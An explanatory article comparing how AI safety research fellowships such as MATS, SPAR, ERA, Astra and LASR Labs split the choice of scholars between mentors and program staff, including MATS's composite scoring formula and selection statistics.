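# How mentors choose their own scholars in AI safety research fellowships

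## What does it mean for mentors to choose their own scholars?

An AI safety research fellowship is a program, usually about three months long, in which people new to the field do supervised research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The supervisor, an established researcher, is called the *mentor*, and the newcomer is called the *scholar*, though many programs say "fellow" or "mentee". A fellowship is more like a very short doctorate than a taught course, because it has little syllabus, the scholar spends most of the time on a single project, and a lot depends on the mentor. MATS, the largest of these programs with public data on its selection, accepts only about 4–7% of applicants.

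MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs cohorts in Berkeley and London. It divides its research into broad tracks, such as empirical work, theory and policy, and each track into *streams*. A stream is one mentor, or a few mentors with a shared research agenda, together with their scholars. Streams are small. In the Winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS expected the median scholar to share a mentor with two others.

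According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, scholars in the Winter 2027 cohort work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, on a stipend of $1,600 a week plus housing, and can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS (2026) told applicants that scholars usually spend the first few weeks settling on a project with the mentor, and often rethink the idea they arrived with. Later they write a research plan, and at the end they present a poster at a symposium. Mentors differ in how much direction they give and in whether they talk mostly about the framing of the problem or about technical details. About three quarters of scholars then stay on for another 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement. A mentor who takes someone on in the autumn may therefore still be working with them more than a year later.

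### One applicant, three admission systems

Programs divide admission decisions between mentors and staff in different ways. In a hypothetical example, an applicant named Ines has a master's degree in mathematics and has reproduced one published result in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Her code works, but she writes it slowly. She would like to work with Holm, an interpretability researcher.

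Suppose first that Holm decides alone. In this model, called *mentor-led review*, each stream judges its own applicants by its own criteria. SPAR, a three-month, part-time remote program, works this way. Holm proposes a project and SPAR's staff decide whether to host it. If they agree, they advertise it and handle the paperwork, while Holm sets the questions, reads the answers and picks whomever he likes, or nobody. He decides how much Ines's slow coding matters. If she has also applied to a second mentor, that mentor judges her separately, so Holm's refusal doesn't hurt her chances there. AI Safety Camp, another three-month online program, gives its project leads the same power over their teams. MATS was close to this model in 2025, when it told applicants that mentors would judge them mainly on the application written for their own stream.

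Suppose that Ines applies to the ERA fellowship, a ten-week program in Cambridge, England. ERA uses *central review*, in which program staff, or graders they set up, judge all applicants by the same criteria. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists the steps as short essays, a first interview for roughly the top 20%, and then a shorter second interview and a reference check. Mentors get involved only after ERA makes its final offers. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Ines could suggest Holm as a mentor and ERA would seriously consider it, but her research manager, a member of ERA's staff, makes the match, and ERA doesn't promise anyone a particular mentor. Holm could presumably decline to supervise her, but she would keep her place and ERA would look for someone else. Fellows in Anthropic's four-month fellowship have more say over what they work on, because they choose from project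 ideas that mentors pitch to them.

The third arrangement, which MATS uses now, combines central review with mentor choice. Ines sends a general application, and MATS evaluates her centrally, which on the empirical track includes standardized tests of research judgment and coding. If she passes, she applies to particular streams, including Holm's. Holm reads her application, may interview her or set her a task, and then either places her on a ranked list or leaves her off it. She ranks the streams too, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to produce at most one offer. Ines therefore needs approval from both MATS and a mentor. If MATS rejects her because of her coding test, no mentor sees her application, including Holm, even if he wouldn't have cared about her speed. If she passes the central stage, the mentors she applies to will read her application, but each of them can still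 reject her.

MATS moved to this system with its Summer 2026 cohort. For that cohort, the graders in central review were language models, which scored applicants' materials against written rubrics before any mentor chose among them.

### Why programs let mentors choose

The most common argument for letting mentors choose their own scholars is that no admissions team knows all of AI safety well, since the field ranges from the mathematics of idealized agents to the drafting of policy. When MATS explained how it had picked its mentors for Winter 2024–25, it described a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often select their own projects, with MATS overseeing each step. The chain was meant to produce reasonable decisions even where MATS's staff were not experts in the relevant research.

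A mentor also has to want to work with the scholar. Many mentors have demanding jobs at AI companies or research nonprofits, and SPAR asks its mentors for between two and ten hours a week. In return, it offers help with their own research and assures prospective mentors that the choice of whom to work with is "entirely up to you". A program would probably struggle to recruit busy people on much worse terms. A mentor who ends up with an unwanted scholar can do the minimum, and neither of them would gain much from an hour a week of grudging supervision.

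SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often look for something very specific, such as economics, a particular programming language or experience of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and that brilliant applicants may miss out because their strengths lie elsewhere. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, used to select its fellows first and then find mentors for them. In 2025 it switched to a "mentor-first approach", in which applicants apply to named mentors, because it said this would give projects a clear scope from the start. Applicants could still choose to have Pivotal match them with a mentor, and Pivotal suggested that those who preferred this also apply to ERA.

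I̶t is worth noticing that these reasons support somewhat different arrangements.

If staff lack expertise, experts should judge the applicants, but a panel of interpretability researchers could assess Ines as well as Holm could, and perhaps better. The need for a willing supervisor is a reason to give Holm a veto, but he can have one without reading every application. If an agenda requires particular skills, Holm could list them for staff to check. That would work for a programming language, but less well for a sense of which research questions are worth asking. Under the current MATS system, mentors still have a veto but no longer do the first reading of applications.

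### The worry about many standards

The drawback of mentor choice is that one program can end up with nearly as many admission standards as it has streams. That number could be large, since MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* describes a cohort of about 120 scholars and 100 mentors. In 2025, MATS told applicants that its process was "not standardized between streams". SPAR consoles rejected applicants with a similar point: "Each mentor decides differently", so a new round brings new judges.

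As a result, mentors can disagree widely about the same applicant. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one person's application to the Summer 2024 round, in which twelve mentors invited the applicant to interview and five accepted them. Both numbers were unusually high for that cohort. An applicant with the same record who applied only to the other seven mentors would not have been accepted.

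An applicant's odds also depend on where everyone else applies. At SPAR in Fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 33% for those who applied to six to ten. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between people who apply to many projects and people who apply to few, but being considered by more mentors should also help.

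How much this matters depends on why mentors disagree. *Mentor taste* is a mentor's own view of what makes a promising researcher or a good piece of research, where it differs from other mentors' views. Holm's taste might help him see something real about Ines that a common standard would miss. It might also be whim, or a fondness for people like himself, and Ines can't tell which from a rejection email. The risk with a common standard is that if it undervalues mathematicians who code slowly, it undervalues all of them, and no second mentor can judge them differently.

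### How to read the selection data

In May 2026, MATS (2026) compiled 31 analyses of applications, mentors' rankings and mentors' later evaluations of their scholars. Many of them use the *composite score*, a single number that MATS computed for each applicant to its Summer 2026 empirical track from ratings of research, technical and soft skills. The analyses most often try to predict whether an applicant was *ranked*, which MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* defines as being on at least one stream's ordered list. Being ranked is easier than getting an offer, because offers stop when the cohort is full. Streams ranked 189 people that summer, and MATS made about 120 offers.

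*Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings of the same people agree, from +1 for identical orders, through 0 for no overall relation, to −1 for exactly reversed ones. MATS compared each stream's list with the order that the composite score would have given. The correlation was +0.88 for Roger Grosse's stream and −0.60 for Arthur Conmy's. Each list had only eight people, so moving one person could change these figures a lot. The effect is larger with five people. If a mentor agrees with the score except for moving its top candidate to the bottom, the correlation drops from +1 to 0.

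*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen selected applicant above a randomly chosen unselected one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC for the composite of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, but 0.68 among the 791 who went on to apply to streams. The lower figure is a better guide to mentors' choices. The higher one is inflated because MATS had used the composite to decide who went forward, so most low scorers never reached a mentor.

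A *standardized coefficient* shows how strongly one attribute is associated with an outcome when the other measured attributes stay fixed. Each attribute is measured in units of its own standard deviation (its typical spread), so that attributes such as mathematics and coding can be compared. For interpretability streams, MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives mathematics a coefficient of +1.16 and software engineering +0.09. In this type of model, +1.16 means that an applicant one standard deviation stronger in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked, while the same step in software engineering made almost no difference. These coefficients describe a pattern among past applicants and don't prove that mentors ranked applicants because of their mathematics.

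Mentors rate their scholars during the program, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well information from the application predicted those ratings. It used R², the *share of variance explained*, which ranges from 0 if the application information accounts for none of the differences in ratings to 1 if it accounts for all of them. In three successive cohorts before Summer 2026, R² was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26. Even in the cohort with the highest R², the application information did not explain about two thirds of the variation in ratings.

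## Who decides at each stage of a MATS application?

### From mentors' questions to central review

In 2022, applying to MATS mostly meant answering a mentor's questions. For the Winter 2022 cohort, MATS listed 17 mentors and asked every applicant for a résumé and written answers to the selection questions for the stream they wanted to join. It promised to assess applicants independently for each stream and warned that the questions could be "quite hard". Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar, who shared a stream, let applicants choose between a set of three problems and a single problem that began "Solve alignment given these relaxations".

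By Summer 2024, MATS had 40 mentors and had added a short form before the mentors' questions. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, applicants who passed this stage chose their streams and then received those mentors' problems, some of which required about ten hours of work. The mentors interviewed the applicants they liked and sent MATS a ranking. According to an applicant's account, *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, MATS then made offers from the top of the rankings until it filled its places, and went further down if somebody declined.

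For the Summer 2025 cohort, MATS told candidates to fill out a general application and then apply to a mentor "who will independently review their application". For Winter 2026, it required a general "pre-application" and at least one stream application. Applicants did not have to pass a central test before writing to a mentor. MATS also let mentors read what an applicant had written for other streams.

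MATS began centralizing selection in Winter 2026. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* classes Winter 2024–25 and Summer 2025 as fully decentralized, Winter 2026 as partly centralized and Summer 2026 as fully centralized. According to MATS, reviewers in Winter 2026 scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The streams also continued their own reviews. In Summer 2026, language models did the scoring instead, and the scores now helped decide who could apply to a stream.

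The number of applicants was probably a major reason. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for Winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for Summer 2026. When every stream reviews its own applicants, someone who applies to nine streams must be reviewed nine times, so the work can grow much faster than the number of applicants. In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three, so mentors who take part in all of them have more rounds of applications to read.

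### The Summer 2026 round

The detailed figures for this round come from the collection of MATS analyses introduced in the previous section. The collection is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author. It appears to be an internal document, since it includes recommendations for the next cohort and notes on software bugs. It is consistent with MATS's public announcement of a cohort of 120 scholars and 100 mentors. The tables are more reliable than the commentary. For example, MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* states in its commentary that the lowest-scoring applicants who reached mentors almost never made a mentor's list, but its table shows that 19% of the lowest tenth did, as did 30% of the third-lowest tenth.

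The round began with a general application, which MATS had shortened so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. Applicants described their background and motivation, chose one or more of five tracks, and could name streams that interested them. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed this screen.

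The language model also compared applicants with descriptions of individual streams and labelled each pairing on a four-step scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors saw these labels later and were free to ignore them. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings in which the person had applied to the stream. The model labelled 91% of them "strong advance" or "lean advance", so the labels can't have narrowed the field much. Mentors listed the applicant in 6% of the "strong advance" cases, 2% of the "lean advance" cases and under 1% of the "lean reject" cases. Some of this agreement may come from mentors following the labels.

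Language models then scored the applications centrally. On the empirical track, by far the largest, their grades produced the composite score, and MATS advanced roughly the top 600 applicants. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, policy and governance applicants had a different rubric, which graded analytical communication instead of technical execution.

That 600 understates how many people mentors considered, because it covers only empirical-track applicants who got through on their composite score. Across all tracks, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream. Another analysis in the collection puts the number reaching this stage at 804, apparently because it uses a status label in MATS's records rather than the stream applications themselves. Central scoring stopped about 60% of the people who had passed the first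 screen if 804 is right, and about 47% if 1,059 is.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes two other routes to mentors. MATS advanced 14 people because they scored in the top 10% on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, and 133 because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Streams ranked five of the 14. MATS had added 15 of the 133 only for Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind interpretability researcher who selects scholars through a separate process. Streams ranked 13 of the other 118, or 11%, compared with 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached mentors. Mentors therefore wanted 18 people from these two routes who might not have reached them under a strict cut-off on the composite.

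About 260 of the empirical applicants whose composite scores fell in the bottom three fifths reached mentors, roughly a quarter of that group, according to MATS's own table. MATS's commentary nevertheless concludes that these applicants "essentially never" did. The special routes admitted only 147 people in total, so they can't account for all 260. The rest presumably got through on a second track, such as theory, because anyone who ticked "empirical" counts as an empirical applicant here.

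Those who got through applied to streams and could rank them by preference. Streams read the applications and ran whatever tests and interviews they wanted. At least one stream took an active interest in 519 people, for instance by inviting them to an interview, and 189 ended up on a list. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waitlist. In the end 108 people accepted.

| Step | Who decided | People remaining |
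|---|---|---|
| General application | The applicant | 2,203 |
| First screen | A language model, applying MATS's minimum standard | 1,991 |
| Central scoring | Language models using MATS's rubrics, plus MATS's exceptions | 1,059 |
| Tests and interviews | Streams | 519 |
| Ranked lists | Streams | 189 |
| Offers | MATS, working from the streams' lists | 126 |
| Acceptance | The applicant | 108 |

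Ranked applicants who had selected the empirical track were more likely to get an offer than those who had selected theory. Among people who selected the empirical track, 147 were ranked and 107 got an offer. Among those who selected theory, 75 were ranked and 36 got an offer straight away. The two groups overlap because many people selected both tracks, and a theory applicant's offer could have come from an empirical stream.

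### How the composite score works

The composite runs from 0 to 4. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

*Relevance* is a multiplier that applies only to research skills and reflects how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they applied to. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent one and 0.60 for a distant one.

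Graders might give Ines, the hypothetical mathematician who codes slowly and has reproduced one interpretability result, 3 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 1 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score would then be 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.1, which would add 0.35 × 2.1 = 0.735 to her composite. Her soft skills would add 0.45. The amount her research score adds depends on where she wants to work.

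| Streams Ines is interested in | Relevance | Research adds | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (direct) | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Model evaluations (adjacent) | 0.85 | 1.28 | 2.46 |
| Cybersecurity (distant) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.09 |

The average composite was 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached mentors and 1.78 among those who didn't, according to MATS. With the same record, Ines would be comfortably above 2.46 if she wanted to do interpretability and well below it if she wanted to do cybersecurity. Raising her software engineering score from 1 to a perfect 4 would add only about 0.32, roughly half of what she loses to the distant multiplier. The multiplier can even reverse the order of two researchers, since a perfect 4 for research in a distant field counts as 2.4, which is less than Ines gets for her 3 in a direct one.

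The composite already includes a judgment about fit, even though it looks like a general measure of ability. Fit is one of the main things mentors are supposed to judge. A mentor who likes to hire outsiders would never see those whom the multiplier had pushed below the cutoff.

The multiplier depends on the streams a person applied to, but the composite helped decide who could apply to streams, so MATS presumably relied on the streams people had named in the general application. Naming streams there was optional on most tracks, and MATS found that 52 of 538 people in one group who later applied to streams had named none. If these early choices did feed into the multiplier, an applicant who ticked a few unfamiliar streams out of curiosity might have lowered their score.

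Two applicants' accounts give conflicting evidence on whether it is reasonable to discount distant experience this much. After a dozen interviews, the applicant in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* believed that machine-learning research close to the mentor's interests mattered much more than anything else. But the applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, who joined an OpenAI stream in Autumn 2026, had research experience only in mathematics and automated planning, and no machine learning on their résumé. The Summer 2026 formula would probably have discounted that experience. Two cases are limited evidence, but the second shows that some mentors will take a person whose past work is some way from their own.

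MATS chose the weights by judgment and later checked them against mentors' decisions on 480 empirical applicants who had reached mentors, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. The weights that best predicted being ranked were 0.57 for research (with relevance included), 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. In the real composite, machine-learning engineering has a weight of 0.175 and mathematics only 0.07. A formula closer to mentors' choices would therefore have been better for Ines.

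Overall, though, the fitted weights did only modestly better than the real ones, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.67. The margins of error overlapped widely, and fitted weights tend to do better on the data they were fitted to. Equal weights for all five grades did as well as the real ones, at 0.68. MATS also tried other values for the multiplier, but none improved the AUC by more than about 0.01, which it took as a reason to leave the formula roughly as it was. But these tests covered only people who had already got through, so they can't show whether mentors would have wanted those the multiplier kept out.

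### The current process

MATS kept the same basic arrangement for Winter 2027, with more testing at the start. In the general application, which closed on 6 September 2026, applicants wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, named two referees, and took a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. Some tracks also had up to three further questions. Applicants could choose from seven tracks: empirical work, theory, forecasting and strategy, policy, systems security, biosecurity, and founding organizations or otherwise building the field.

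The next stage, which MATS calls "central evaluations", took place in September. Applicants to the empirical track took one or two standardized assessments covering research taste and technical implementation, with three to five hours for the coding part. Those who did well enough could apply to streams. On the other six tracks, people who passed the general application went directly to choosing streams. Central review is a much bigger hurdle for an empirical applicant like Ines than for a policy applicant. MATS tells applicants what the assessments cover but not how it weighs them, so it is unclear whether the Summer 2026 formula still applies.

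The research-taste assessment used to be part of the mentors' stage. In Summer 2026, individual empirical streams decided whether to use a test of this kind, and 393 of the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors took it, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. That analysis suggested making the test compulsory, partly because applicants who took it already had higher composite scores than those who didn't, which made its results hard to interpret. By Autumn 2026, the assessment was part of the central stage.

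Applicants who get through choose their streams, rank them and answer each stream's questions. Most questions need short answers, though some streams require a research proposal. Applicants can choose any number of streams, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. For Winter 2027, mentors had October and early November to read applications, set work tests, hold interviews and rank the applicants they wanted. After the matching process, MATS planned to send offers by mid-November, for a start on 19 January 2027.

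The mentors' part still takes up most of an applicant's time. The person who joined the OpenAI stream in Autumn 2026 spent about two hours on the general application and four preparing for and taking the central tests. They then spent 20 to 25 hours, mostly within about a week, answering 14 questions for nine streams, and another ten preparing for the one interview that resulted. Their coding test score of 435 out of 600 seemed low compared with what other applicants were reporting online, but they still got the interview, and they had the impression that their written answer was the main reason.

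Applications for Summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026, and the program will run from 1 June to 20 August. As of early December, MATS has announced no changes to the selection process for that round. It lists the same seven tracks and describes the stages the same way as for Winter 2027.

### What mentors gave up and what they kept

In 2022, anyone who answered a stream's questions could expect to be assessed for that stream. MATS now decides which applications reach the mentors. In Summer 2026, 1,144 applicants did not reach the streams' review, presumably nearly all because MATS had screened them out.

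This saved mentors a lot of reading, though they still had plenty. People who reached the streams applied to between eight and nine each on average, which came to roughly 200 applications per stream. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey had nearly 400 and ranked five people. If all 2,203 original applicants had applied to streams at the same rate, mentors would have had about 19,000 applications to read instead of about 9,100. The real saving was probably smaller, because people with low composites tended to apply to fewer streams, as MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows.

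Mentors made the final choice, and they were more selective than the central stage. Of the 1,059 people who applied to streams, 870 were not on any mentor's list. Almost everyone with a composite score in the top fifth of the empirical track reached the mentors, but only 29% of that group made a list. MATS could encourage mentors to consider an applicant by adding them to the pool or through the language model's labels, but the mentors decided whether to rank them.

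Mentors had less freedom to choose applicants who hadn't passed the central stage. Streams ranked none of the 892 empirical applicants who never reached the stream stage. The clearest way around the central score was a separate selection process like Nanda's. Fourteen of the people he had been training failed the central stage in Summer 2026, and MATS found that eight of them ended up on a ranked list, mostly through his process.

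## How do other fellowships divide the choice between mentors and staff?

MATS applicants go through a central stage before mentors choose among them. Most other fellowships also involve both staff and mentors, but they divide the work very differently. SPAR's mentors do almost all the choosing, while LASR Labs accepts people before they know who will supervise them.

The table below includes Astra, a full-time fellowship of about five months run by Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. It also includes PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety; LASR Labs, in London, which forms small teams that each write a paper; and GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance and hosts fellows in London for three months. "Not stated" means the program doesn't specify this for applicants. Where a program doesn't say who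 does the first screening, the table lists its staff, which is an assumption.

| Program | First screening | Who sets questions and tests | Final choice | When the scholar learns who the mentor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Mentor | Mentor, plus a general form | Mentor | With the offer |
| AI Safety Camp | Project lead | Not stated | Project lead | With the offer |
| MATS | MATS | MATS, then mentors | Mentors rank, MATS makes offers | With the offer |
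| Pivotal | Staff | Staff and mentors | Not stated | Apparently with the offer |
| Astra, strategy and governance | Staff | Mentors, after the first screening | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra, empirical | Staff | Staff and host organizations | Not stated | At the start of the program |
| PIBBSS | Staff | Not stated | Not stated | During the interviews |
| Anthropic Fellows | Constellation | Not stated | Not stated | Around the start of the program |
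| ERA | Staff | Staff | Staff | After the offer |
| GovAI | Staff | Staff | Staff | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | Staff | Staff | Staff | After the first week |

### SPAR

Kairos, which runs SPAR, chooses the projects and lets mentors choose the people. A project has to suit three months of part-time work and have a clear account of how it would reduce catastrophic risk. Senior researchers can propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, but junior ones are expected to stay close to their existing research.

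SPAR applicants fill in a general form and then apply to particular projects. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes applying to five SPAR projects for Fall 2025, which took about eight hours. Three of the projects had their own essay questions. Two mentors offered half-hour interviews, mostly about the project and what the applicant had written. SPAR didn't ask for references.

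SPAR then rejected yeedrag from all five projects. Both mentors who had interviewed yeedrag asked what had happened and were surprised by the answer. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag joined the program after a conversation with Kairos. Even when mentors make the whole decision, staff still have to collect and send out the results. Errors at that stage are hard for staff to notice because they haven't formed their own opinion of the applicant.

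SPAR has grown quickly, from 46 projects in Spring 2025 to more than 80 in Fall 2025 and more than 130 in Spring 2026. It called the Spring 2026 round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. It had expected to accept just over 200 people in Fall 2025 and ended up with 309, nearly four per project. In January 2026, Kairos said there would probably be no further round until the fall.

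Mentor-led review makes this kind of growth easier. Each new project's mentor reads its applications, so SPAR can add projects without hiring anyone to assess applicants. SPAR's staff mainly have to assess prospective mentors. For Spring 2026, SPAR allowed ten days for this, from 5 to 15 December.

Mentors also had a tight schedule. Applications for that round opened on 17 December and closed on 14 January, and SPAR planned to send decisions from 2 February. A mentor who waited for the deadline would have had less than three weeks to read what might be hundreds of applications and hold interviews.

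SPAR told applicants in Spring 2025 that "many" mentors start reading applications as soon as they arrive, and in Fall 2025 that "most" do. A few Fall 2025 projects started before the rest of the program and focused on applications from the first two weeks. SPAR advises people to apply early because popular projects fill up fast.

### AI Safety Camp and Pivotal

AI Safety Camp works much like SPAR, but its organizers put more effort into the projects. For the January to April 2026 camp, they promised a call with an organizer to everyone who applied on time to lead a project. Prospective leads had three weeks after the deadline to improve their proposals. The organizers judged the revised version on how it would make the world safer, whether the plan was realistic, what harm it might do, and whether the lead had the skills and time to complete it. They would reject a project if they thought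 it would advance AI capabilities more than safety.

After that, the leads chose their team members. AI Safety Camp accepted applications until 23 November, and the leads had until 21 December to decide. Leads have to work on the project for at least ten hours a week, whereas a SPAR mentor can commit as few as two. Some leads have only recently finished a fellowship themselves. Letting the leads pick makes sense because they are choosing colleagues as much as students.

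For its summer 2026 cohort, Pivotal asked applicants to complete a main form, which most people could finish in under an hour, and a 15-to-30-minute section for each mentor they wanted. Shortlisted applicants then did a short video interview, a work task specific to the mentor, and a personal interview. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants, for a cohort of about 25, and says that a strong match with one mentor can matter more than overall background. This suggests that mentors have a lot of influence, but Pivotal doesn't say who draws up the shortlist or what happens if a mentor and the staff disagree.

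MARS, a mostly online program that begins with two weeks in Cambridge, screens people before they apply to projects. This also has a drawback for applicants, who may pass the first screening and then find no project that interests them, as yeedrag did. At SPAR, applicants can look through the projects first and skip the application if none appeals to them.

### Astra and PIBBSS

Astra has two streams, each with many mentors and its own selection procedure. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* lists an initial screening, then "mentor-specific screening", such as a work test or a request for writing samples, and then an interview. Most fellows in this stream work on their mentor's research priorities. A small number do independent research, for which Constellation says it has a high bar.

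The empirical stream of the Astra Fellowship looks more centralized. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, applicants for the cohort that began in September 2026 went through an initial screening, a coding test and referral check, work tests and an interview. Constellation says it pairs fellows with mentors at the start of the program, when their host organization pitches projects to them.

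In practice, individual organizations had a say well before that, at least in the previous round. yeedrag, who applied for the cohort starting in January 2026, took a five-hour research assessment and also received work tests from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute. yeedrag then interviewed with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, which hadn't sent a work test, and was offered a place with another researcher, Scott Emmons. So yeedrag knew the mentor's name when accepting, which doesn't fit well with pairing at the start. Constellation may have changed the process since then, or "paired" may refer to a final step after the host organization has chosen.

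The difference may be partly due to the kind of mentors each branch has. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 11 empirical mentors, five of them from Redwood Research and two from Truthful AI. Colleagues at one organization can share applicants, and a fellow who suits one of them may well suit another. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors, one is independent and the rest come from ten organizations. Past fellows in that branch have worked on subjects as different as AI verification and trends in AI progress, so a single test would be harder to design.

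PIBBSS combines selection with matching. For the fellowship that began in Cape Town in November 2026, PIBBSS asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, with work samples optional. Up to three rounds of interviews followed, in which applicants discussed their interests, developed a project proposal and matched with a mentor. Applicants didn't need a project beforehand, which suits them because they are mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields. An ecologist, for example, may have a lot of knowledge that is useful for AI safety without knowing which questions it could help answer or who works on them. PIBBSS doesn't say whether a mentor can turn down someone the staff want.

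### Programs that choose scholars first

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship apply to the program rather than to individual mentors. According to Anthropic's job description for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, the selection process consists of an application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. Constellation manages the applications and interviews. Fellows also go through "a project selection & mentor matching process", which Anthropic scheduled for March 2025 for the first cohort, the month those fellows started. Anthropic doesn't say whether mentors conduct the interviews, or what it does when several fellows want the same project.

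LASR Labs waits even longer. Applications for its program starting on 11 January 2027 closed in September, and it hadn't announced the supervisors when it invited people to apply. Applicants take a skills assessment and have an interview. Those who get in spend the first week studying a handful of possible projects and then say which they prefer. LASR's staff then put them into teams of three or four.

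yeedrag disliked this system and called it risky for anyone with a clear agenda, because there might be no suitable project. Ines, the mathematician from the earlier example, could get a place at LASR and discover that Holm wasn't supervising anyone that winter. LASR has a reasonable argument on the other side, though. It considers the choice of question to be one of the most important decisions in research, and difficult for newcomers to make, so it gives them a week of guided practice. People who apply to SPAR have to make the same choice from a web page. I̶f Ines were sure about interpretability, SPAR would probably suit her better, but LASR might be better for someone who wasn't sure.

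GovAI's fellows may not have a project until well after they are selected. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes three selection rounds: a written application with a 20-minute reasoning test for some candidates, a paid work test, and an interview with reference checks. Each fellow gets a supervisor from GovAI's team or network, spends two weeks exploring the field, and then chooses a topic with the supervisor's advice. GovAI doesn't say when it assigns supervisors or whether they take part in the interviews.

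Fellowships that review applications centrally can still have researchers judge the research. yeedrag's final interview at ERA was with Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He asked difficult, abstract questions for an hour, and yeedrag considered ERA's process the best they went through.

### Why the procedures differ

How a fellowship divides the choice probably depends most on where the project comes from. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the project exists before anyone applies, and the person who proposed it knows best what help it needs. At GovAI, mentors have no project to judge applicants against, so the program looks for more general strengths, including the ability to prioritize between research directions, which its fellows have to do almost immediately.

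This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's mentors also bring their own projects. Anthropic's fellowship and LASR cover a fairly narrow range of work, nearly all of it technical and mostly experiments on AI models. Someone who codes well and understands machine learning could be useful on many of their projects, so it makes sense to test for those skills first and decide the pairings later. SPAR's projects include law, economics and biosecurity as well as machine learning, so its mentors would learn little from any single test.

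Money and time also affect how programs divide the choice. Astra pays $8,400 a month and provides up to $15,000 a month for computing, so an empirical fellow can cost it about $117,000 over five months, before any staff time. SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't pay their participants. When a SPAR mentor chooses badly, much of the loss is the mentor's own wasted hours and stalled project. A bad choice at Astra also wastes the program's money and a place that someone else could have used.

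Paid programs seem to check people more carefully. None of the three unpaid programs on yeedrag's list asks for references, while five of the ten paid ones do. Paid programs are also harder to get into. In a guide to AI safety programs for early-career researchers, Mikhail estimates that full-time, paid, on-site fellowships accept 3% to 10% of applicants, compared with about 20% for people who applied to three to five SPAR projects. But cost explains the additional checks better than it explains who makes the final choice. Pivotal, for example, is full-time and funded, yet it moved towards mentor choice in 2025.

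Who funds the fellows also matters. Anthropic funds its own fellows and says that over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. It therefore has reason to care whether a fellow would be useful to several teams, and not only to one mentor for four months. SPAR's mentors have no such reason, although some do hire their mentees.

Having many mentors doesn't necessarily mean a program needs central review. MATS decided it did, but SPAR has more projects than MATS has mentors and manages without it. A large program can't easily copy LASR or PIBBSS, though. Newcomers can study a handful of projects in a week, but not 130, and PIBBSS can hold several rounds of interviews because it has only about 20 places to fill. With 130 projects, applicants have to narrow the list themselves before anyone interviews them.

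## What do mentors ask applicants to do?

What applicants do after picking mentors depends on the mentors. One may want a paragraph about past experience, another a proposal for a new experiment, and a third nothing beyond the form the applicant has already filled in. A paragraph can show what somebody has done and whether they understand the mentor's field, but only a longer task can show how they do research. Longer tasks take more of applicants' time, usually without pay, and the submissions take mentors longer to read. Most mentors therefore ask everyone for something short and give longer tasks only to a shortlist. Neel Nanda, who selects his MATS scholars separately, instead gives every applicant a longer task at the start.

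### Written questions and proposals

In Summer 2024, MATS showed applicants its mentors in three batches. Ten of the 18 mentors in the first batch set questions, requesting answers that ranged from a few sentences to several hundred words. Across all three batches, mentors asked applicants to describe their machine learning experience, suggest a follow-up to an existing paper, or discuss a conceptual problem in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). At least one asked applicants to run an experiment in an online coding notebook.

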